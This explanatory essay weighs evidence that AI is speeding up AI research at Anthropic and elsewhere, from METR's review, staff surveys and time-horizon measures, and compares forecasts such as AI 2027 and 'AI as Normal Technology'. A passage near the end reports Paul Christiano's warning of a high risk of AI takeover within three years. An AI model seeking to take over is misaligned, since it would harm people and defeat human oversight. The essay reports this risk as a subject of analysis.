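The main surviving evidence is a chart of combined test scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The public has never used some of the models on the chart. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026. They affect the result, since an earlier estimate without them was about 1.7.

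METR also tried other statistical methods, sets of tests and selections of models. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, with most near 2. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

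Toby Ord also gets about 1.4, by a different method. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump makes the rest of the line less steep. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part that Anthropic didn't redact.

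Shlegeris is probably right about METR's reasoning, but his reply can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR. A better answer to Ord is that METR saw the compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But one unusually large training run can substantially change a trend that is only a year long. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

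| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR, from Anthropic's test scores | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of method and data | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for the larger training run | about 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

All of these figures come from well-specified tasks. METR uses the term for tasks that a program or a language model can grade, as opposed to "messy" ones that are harder to define, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The gap between passing a test and doing acceptable work can be large even in programming. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that the people in charge of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the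 automatic tests. Even if AI is improving twice as fast at passing such tests, it may be improving more slowly at writing code that people want.

Real progress can also fail to show up in the scores. The models' mathematics scores haven't been improving much faster, yet in the same period AI has helped solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

### Anthropic's own threshold

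Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the company's pace of progress. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 public risk report that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

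METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

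Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the announcement is better evidence of what Anthropic expects next than of any change between August and November.

### From 1.9 to a speed-up of about 1.7

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The new pace is 1.9 times the old one, an increase of 0.9. If AI causes 80% of that increase, it adds 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one.

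You could also treat AI and the other causes as factors that multiply each other. AI's factor is then 1.9 to the power 0.8, or 1.67. Both methods give about 1.7.

The uncertainty in the starting figure matters more than the choice of method. AI's part is about 1.3 if the true acceleration is 1.4, and 2.6 if it is 3.

The evidence for the 80% is much weaker than the evidence for the 1.9. METR reached the 80% partly by elimination. Training compute hadn't grown unusually fast, and hiring or a single research breakthrough couldn't easily explain a speed-up that lasted a year. The timing also fits, since the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR's interviews with staff supported the estimate too. One researcher described finding promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

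But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability had already sped up in 2024, apparently because companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A better training method can speed up progress whether or not AI helped invent it.

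### Developers who felt faster and were slower

The most dramatic evidence comes from Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model, who said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the figure was about half that. METR gathered these answers from interviews and informal polls on Slack.

Such answers may be unreliable. In 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) puts their average error at 40 percentage points, which implies that they felt about 20% faster.

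The AI of early 2025 was far weaker than today's, so that trial can't show that AI slows developers down now. But it showed that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

METR started a follow-up trial later in 2025, but the method stopped working because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One developer told METR (2026) that it was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some refused to take part. Others left out the tasks on which AI would help most, in case they were randomly assigned to do them without it. Another developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

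Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR considered the data from this follow-up too compromised to give a reliable figure, although some people have cited it as proof of an 18% productivity gain. METR (2026) still concludes that the newer AI was making developers materially faster, and that the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggested, because the missing tasks were the ones where AI was most useful.

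Other estimates are much lower than Anthropic's twelvefold figure. METR's *Featured Research* reports that METR asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before Claude Mythos was announced, estimated that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working about 1.6 times as fast as they would without AI.

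METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, objecting to the number of people asked and how Anthropic framed the questions. The twelvefold figure comes from an even less formal survey, so it is not a reliable measurement.

### How twelvefold productivity fits a 1.7-fold pace

Even if every employee answered accurately, a twelvefold gain in productivity could still produce a 1.7-fold gain in the pace of progress.

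One reason is that people tend to think of the tasks where AI helps. Suppose a researcher spends 45% of her time on such tasks, mostly coding, and AI makes her 12 times as fast at them. A job that used to take her 100 hours now takes about 59, with 55 spent on the other work and just under 4 on the tasks where AI helps. Overall, she is about 1.7 times as fast. If AI did those tasks instantly, she would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

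Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In the OpenAI figures that Ho and Whitfill used, about two-thirds of research spending went on compute. If progress depends on labour and compute in those proportions, and each can partly replace the other, the pace of progress rises with the cube root of labour. The table shows the resulting pace at several levels of productivity if the supply of chips follows its earlier trend.

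| True gain in researchers' productivity | Gain in the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 |
| 5-fold | 1.7 |
| 6-fold | 1.8 |
| 12-fold | 2.3 |

So a twelvefold gain would imply a pace of 2.3, which is inside METR's range but above its central figure. Modest exaggeration of the gain would explain the difference. The developers in the 2025 trial thought their tasks took about 80% of the usual time when they actually took 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error here would reduce the gain from 12 to 8, and the pace to 2.

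Timing also explains some of the difference. The twelvefold figure is for the best model staff had in the autumn, while the 1.9 figure covers a whole year, and staff had weaker models for much of it.

The amount of code is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that this implies a gain of more than twofold in what each researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. (He notes that others at METR disagree.)

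Suppose that coding and everything else count equally towards a result, in the same kind of formula. Eight times the code with no more of everything else then gives only the square root of 8, or about 2.8, times the research. If the two were useful only in fixed proportions, extra code alone would add nothing. But then people who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code, because doubling their other work to match would take all their time. An eightfold rise suggests that the proportions aren't fixed, or that much of the code has little value.

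One reader who replied to Kwa described a case of the second kind. The reader's team could test more product ideas than before, but found good ones about as often as it used to.

### Fifteen-minute tasks and day-long projects

OpenAI's internal data from September 2026 look less impressive than Anthropic's. Its AI completed 86% of tasks under 15 minutes without help, and its 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes.

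A time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR devised the measure because AI systems kept getting nearly perfect scores on existing tests, so researchers had to switch to harder ones and couldn't compare old models with new. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks and used human completion times to put them on one scale. The easiest were 66 small steps in software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest were research problems on which experts could spend eight hours.

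In METR's original study, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR later found broadly similar rates in areas such as science and self-driving. But this measure can also run out of hard tasks. Understanding AI notes that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's set, the extent of its abilities became difficult to determine.

An AI's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR's best-known figures are for a 50% success rate, while OpenAI's 15 minutes is for 80%. Suppose an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If it completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, it will complete half of the tasks that take about 47 minutes, so its horizon at 50% is about three times its horizon at 80%.

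Suppose an eight-hour project consists of 32 steps of 15 minutes each. If the AI succeeds at each step 86% of the time and the errors are independent, its chance of getting all 32 right is 0.86 to the power of 32, which is about 0.8%, or 1 in 125. On this reasoning, an AI that is quite good at short tasks would almost always fail at a day's work.

But an agent can often notice its mistakes and try again, for example when a program crashes, a test fails, or a result looks absurd. If it notices a share *s* of its failed attempts and repeats the step until it either succeeds or fails without noticing, its chance of completing the step correctly is 0.86 / (1 − 0.14*s*).

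| Share of failed steps the agent notices | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% |

The agent's skill at each step is the same in every row, so the change from nearly certain failure to nearly certain success comes from how well it checks its work. This helps explain why AI does best in programming and mathematics, where checking often takes little effort. It is also a reason to expect less from AI in research that depends on judgement. An agent that picks an unpromising idea at step 3 may carry out the other 29 steps perfectly without discovering the mistake.

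Errors also tend to cluster. An AI may be good at every part of one project and bad at every part of another. In the extreme case, it completes all the steps in 86% of projects and none in the other 14%. Its success rate is then 86% both for a single step and for a whole day's work. The average for short tasks therefore can't be used to predict how the AI will do on long ones, which have to be tested directly.

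### A quarter of the work, and none of it alone

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude does. In its August 2025 study, 132 of its engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). A year later, Anthropic's data suggested that Claude was doing 26% of the research work with only high-level supervision, up from almost none at the start of 2026. The same data included no tasks that Claude did fully autonomously.

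People who expect an explosion quote the 26% and sceptics quote the zero, but both figures can be right because they are for different levels of independence. The 26% is for work under high-level supervision, where a person chooses the goal, checks the results from time to time and decides whether they are good enough. The zero is for full autonomy, where nobody does those things. A manager who delegates a quarter of her department's work has handed over a lot, even if she still decides what the department should do.

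METR's findings are similar. Employees told it that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Delegating 26% of the work can't by itself explain a 1.7-fold pace. If the delegated work took people no time, they would finish everything in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.7, they would also have to do the other 74% of the work about 26% faster. Much of the gain would then come from AI helping people with work they still do themselves.

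The rise from almost nothing to a quarter in eight months was fast, but it may not continue at that pace to 100%, because companies probably start by delegating the work that is easiest to check. The last quarter of the work may include choosing which research to do, where a mistake can take months to show up. How quickly the zero figure rises is likely to be more informative than how quickly the 26% figure does.

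### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The science-fiction author and technology investor Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps build better AI but argues that this feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself.

If a feedback loop is just strong enough to sustain itself, each improvement in AI leads to another of the same size. If the loop is five times too weak, an improvement of 1 leads to another of 1/5, then 1/25, and so on, for a total of 1.25. If it is ten times too weak, the total is 1.11. Loops this weak would add to whatever progress AI companies made by other means, but would never cause runaway growth.

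METR's result is consistent with this. Anthropic used increasing amounts of compute throughout the year, and better AI made its researchers more productive. Together, these could double the pace even if the loop can't keep speeding up research without continued growth in compute.

Cunningham and colleagues find a smaller gap than Naam does. They estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 9%. The loop would need 15% to sustain itself, so it is too weak by a factor of less than two. In the same simple picture, an initial improvement would grow to about 2.5 times its original size. The 9% figure is rough, so this doesn't show that Naam is wrong, but it does make a fivefold or tenfold shortfall look too pessimistic.

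The strength of the loop can also change. If it doubled with each generation of models, a fivefold shortfall would disappear after two or three generations and a tenfold one after three or four. The productivity that Anthropic's staff reported did double within a few months, but such reports are weak evidence, and productivity isn't the same as the strength of the loop.

The tasks that AI can't yet speed up are another reason for doubt. If they limit research as a whole as much as they limited the researcher who coded 12 times as fast, the gains from AI will shrink unless AI also learns to do them or companies can get more chips.

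The reply to concerns about bottlenecks is that AI is learning to do some of the slow parts of research, and that nobody has yet seen the limit. METR looked for shortages of compute, data and ideas that would hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months and found no strong evidence of any. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic removed the details. Several forecasters still moved their predicted dates for superintelligence earlier after reading the study.

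The next year of test scores should help settle the matter. If Anthropic's models keep improving at 1.9 times the old rate until October 2027, that would be a large and lasting gain from AI, but it would resemble the factory with better machines. If the rate rises to 3 or 4 times the old one while compute grows no faster than before, it will be much harder to argue that the loop is weak.

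## The AI 2027 scenario and the forecasts that compete with it

METR's study led many forecasters to change their dates, including the team behind *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project published this scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy AI assistants of 2025 to a superintelligence in December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranks first all-time in a forecasting contest at the research institute RAND, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

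The scenario has two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races on. The racing version has these dates:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
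| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human's | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task much better than the best human | December 2027 |

A superhuman coder can carry out any experiment but may not know which ones are worth running. Kokotajlo's team calls the skill of choosing experiments "research taste", and in their scenario it is the last thing human researchers contribute.

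In AI 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 3 times as fast in January 2027, 10 times in June and 50 times in September, when the company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week. These figures exclude gains from using more compute. AI 2027 estimates that those gains normally account for about half of AI progress, so making algorithmic progress 10 times as fast makes overall progress only about 5 times as fast.

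### A century of research in nine months

For each step from the coder to superintelligence, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help or extra compute, and how much faster AI would make the work.

| Step | Years for humans alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end of step | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
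| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 5 months |

At 25 times the normal speed, 19 years of research takes about nine months. At 250 times, it takes less than one. The speed rises during the step, so the answer comes out at about four months. Humans alone would need 118 years for all three steps, which the scenario fits into nine months. (The median estimates add up to thirteen months, so the story moves faster than its authors' own middle forecast.)

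Most of these inputs are educated guesses. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but overall progress only five times faster, because researchers must still wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They also give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the four years fall to zero.

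The last step, to superintelligence, is the most uncertain. AI 2027 gives an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years for how long humans would need to complete it, and even at 2,000 times the normal speed, a million years of research would take 500 years. If a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, AI 2027 puts superintelligence between June 2027 and a date after 2100, a much wider range than "December 2027" alone suggests.

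The AI Futures Project replaced this calculation within a year with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the original, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 70% as long as the one before. Doublings shorten in this way when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The new model tests whether better research taste could keep the loop accelerating without more compute or better coding. With Lifland's settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before in the median case, and the doublings speed up in only 38% of the simulations. A runaway loop is therefore no longer the expected outcome, although growing supplies of compute could still carry AI to superintelligence in the model.

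### The most likely year and the median

The group called 2027 the most likely single year for the scenario's events. The most likely year can differ from the median, the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the other 55% thinly over later decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median falls after 2029.

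Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median forecast was close to the scenario's dates when the team began writing. By publication it had slipped to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario". In the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, three forecasts of when a superhuman coder would arrive had medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033.

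After the group published its new model at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new median, and had mistaken results based on Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's own date had moved from 2028 to around 2030.

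### How the dates moved

The first revisions after publication moved the forecast later. A correction in July 2025 delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about a year and a half. The December 2025 model added three to five years, mainly because the group had found mistakes in its own work and less because of new evidence about AI. The old model ignored that software improvements get harder to find, left out the compute that experiments need, and contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

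The December model also introduced a milestone called the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder of 2025, which also had to work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The table shows the date by which each forecaster thought an automated coder had a 50% chance of having arrived.

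| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April change came mostly from evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time horizons METR measures were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had assumed. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement, and it shows how uncertain the link is between a test score and a milestone.

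By August the group preferred a method that didn't depend on this link. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. Kokotajlo guessed that the current speed-up was twofold, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the gain doubles every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, the date is November 2027.

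Kokotajlo found it encouraging that this method, the time horizons and a projection of AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all of them, and the group conceded that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland used the same model and much the same evidence, but his 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030.

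In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared the scenario with events and found that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. By August they put it at 70–90%. The scenario was right that coding automation would be the main story of early 2026 and roughly right that Chinese AI would be about six months behind. It was wrong that China would merge its AI companies' research into one national effort in mid-2026, and wrong about how much the public would care about AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own forecast, as Kurzweil did, but they had written down numbers that other people can check.

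### The 4% surprise

In November 2026 the group changed its forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which they calculated was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development.

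That milestone is harder to reach than an automated coder, so this was a bigger change than the dates suggest. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median was about 2030. But the definition had also become easier to meet. The superhuman researcher of 2025 had to work 30 times as fast as the best human, while the 2026 version only has to be good enough that a company would prefer it to the world's best researchers working without AI.

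The group gave a separate forecast for AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task and could automate all white-collar work. The authors' estimates of the chance that it would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

Less than three months earlier, the forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. One of the main possible causes they identify is how the model handles coding by AI that falls just short of an automated coder.

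They then estimated the date for a superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the old model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

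The February date needs the most caution. If fewer than 4% of simulations match the new evidence, keeping only those leaves the ones with the most extreme inputs. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

A surprise of this size can also mean that the measurement is wrong. Suppose (these numbers are invented) a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a true speed-up of 1.7 or more. A study would report a speed-up that large half the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should raise her 4% to about 17%, a big change that still leaves the speed-up unlikely. The forecasters in the AI Futures Project raised their estimate by much more. They had some reason to, because their model had already been badly wrong once and its 4% didn't deserve much trust. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration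 of only 1.3, in which case most of the dates in the table would be too early.

Ramez Naam thinks the group is following the wrong data altogether. In the scenario, AI in March 2027 can complete software tasks that would take a person years, with 80% reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, compares this with OpenAI's 15-minute horizon for real work at the same reliability, which grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies. This is strong evidence against the scenario's time-horizon curve, but weaker evidence against the November forecast, which is based mainly on how fast AI is improving.

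### How much should a good forecast move?

The group moved its forecast dates later, then earlier, then much earlier. Probability theory offers a more exact way to test whether these revisions are evidence that the group is guessing, as some people suspect.

Suppose a forecaster gives an automated coder a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and an important study is due next month. She thinks the study is equally likely to raise her estimate to 60% or lower it to 20%. The average of those two estimates is 40%, so her expected revision is zero. If the average were 50%, she would already have reason to forecast 50%.

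A calibrated forecaster can still expect to revise her forecast in one direction most of the time. If the study has an 80% chance of being encouraging, an encouraging result might raise her forecast only to 45%, while a discouraging one might lower it to 20%. The average, weighted by probability, is again 40%, because the drop is four times as large as the rise but only a quarter as likely.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next update to go that way. Taken literally, this breaks the rule, since he should have moved his forecast at once. His next update did go earlier, as he had predicted. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the reactions to METR's study in November. He wrote that many people should have updated sooner, because AI companies had been reporting the speed-up for months.

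Medians can also exaggerate how much someone has changed their mind. If a forecaster gives an event a 45% chance of happening in 2027 and a 55% chance of happening in 2035, her median is 2035. If new evidence raises the chance for 2027 to 55%, her median moves eight years earlier, to 2027, although the probability changed by only ten points. Lifland's very wide range in August made his median sensitive in this way.

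Revisions in both directions count slightly in the group's favour, because revisions in only one direction would suggest a bias. But they don't show that its forecasts are accurate, since someone who picked a new date at random every quarter would also move it both ways.

The size of a forecaster's revisions also matters. If she is calibrated, the squared changes in her probability should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known, where p is her starting probability. If she starts at 50%, the expected total is 0.25. If she then moves to 20%, 70% and 30%, she has already reached 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.50, twice the expected total. One case like this could be bad luck, but several would suggest that she overreacts to news. The AI Futures Project publishes whole probability curves, so somebody could eventually run this check on its forecasts.

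### Panels, surveys and the wording of the question

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, reported much later dates from outside panels. It asked them when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in such tournaments.

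Because the question includes the word "every", the answer would be 2050 if AI met the standard for accountants and programmers in 2029 but for judges only in 2050. The panels also weren't asked when AI will take over AI research. They answered in April and May, before METR's study and the most dramatic results in mathematics.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform people at every task, but 2116 for when all human occupations would be fully automatable. Every occupation consists of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first, and this inconsistency makes it hard to put much weight on either.

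In the same series of surveys, researchers were also asked about an intelligence explosion. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked them in 2016 about an argument very like Good's, that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of those who answered, 12% thought the argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. A repeat in 2023 got similar answers. About half the respondents therefore gave the argument roughly even odds or better, but the question gave no date and assumed that AI was already doing the research.

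Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several of these groups with what AI had done over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' views on next year's test scores, but a weaker reason to discount their views on 2047.

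Company leaders can also make predictions specific enough to be proven wrong soon. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that prediction checkable, then argued that it probably wouldn't come true.

### Patel, Erdil and Christiano

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or further. A major reason for the shorter forecast was the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI quickly went from solving exercises to settling problems that had been open for decades.

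This is a good answer to the claim that AI can only rearrange what people already know. The comparison with AI research is weaker, because testing a new training method, unlike checking a proof, may take weeks on thousands of chips.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, is more sceptical about the loop. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil had earlier argued that research needs compute and experiments as well as thinking, so adding many artificial researchers wouldn't be enough. The available data can't yet settle how far extra researchers can substitute for chips.

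Erdil gives a 20% chance of an explosion within about two years, which is surprisingly high for a forecaster people often describe as cautious.

Paul Christiano's position has attracted the most attention, partly because he used to be known for arguing that AI would take off slowly. He helped invent the standard way of training AI on human feedback and now sits on OpenAI's board. In November, he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government.

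Both statements are about catastrophe, which depends on how capable the AI is, what it does and how people respond. Someone could agree with Christiano's timetable for AI research and still think a takeover very unlikely. "Reasonable chance" is also too vague to score. Mother Jones reports that even most people who fear such disasters expect them in years rather than months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of their fears, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

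### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the main alternative to AI 2027 in the same month. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and they consider electricity a "normal" technology too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating four stages of what people call AI progress: researchers invent a better method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. The last stages are usually the slowest. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers.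 Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine, because hospitals and regulators will want evidence that it is safe.

Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, similarly said in early 2026 that the enormous inertia of the real world will delay any complete change in society (quoted in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*).

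The best reply is that an intelligence explosion wouldn't depend on institutions such as hospitals adopting AI. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes obstacles to AI progress, such as a shortage of compute, from obstacles to automating the economy, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. In the scenario, the crucial months of progress take place inside one company, which owns the chips, writes the software and uses its best model before anyone else can. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the effects on society, but it wouldn't stop the company from using AI to build better AI.

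People who expect fast change also point out that some AI products have spread quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that Anthropic's coding tool was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. But revenue measures the early stages of adoption better than the later ones. Programmers can install a coding tool in an afternoon, and a bank can buy one for every employee without changing how it approves loans.

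The two sides have since come to agree on a good deal. In a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI 2027 team agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built AI able to do essentially everything people can. They also agreed that such an AI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. They still disagreed about how soon that might happen. METR's study is relevant to that disagreement but provides little evidence about adoption, so someone who expects slow adoption can accept all of METR's numbers.

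### Which disagreements are about facts

The dates 2027, 2040 and 2050 look like rival answers to one question, but they belong to different questions.

| Forecaster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | When will a company prefer AI alone to the best human AI researchers without AI, if nobody slows down? | probably 2027 |
| Patel | When will AI match the best experts in every field? | by 2030 |
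| Erdil | When will AI automate all work? | median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | When will AI beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it happens this century? | median 2050 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | How long will AI take to transform the economy? | decades |

Most of the forecasts in this table are compatible. AI might take over AI research in 2027, match top experts at nearly everything by 2030 and still need until 2040 or later to automate physical work, while a few office jobs remain unautomated until 2050. If governments paused AI development in early 2027, the forecast by Lifland and colleagues would be neither right nor wrong, because it assumes no such slowdown.

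The main disagreement is about what happens once AI can do most AI research. Lifland expects it to speed up progress in everything else within a year or two, while Erdil expects shortages of compute and experiments to slow it. Test scores may not settle this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people with similar forecasts of test scores can still disagree about the dates of the big milestones, citing Lifland and Mechanize as its example.

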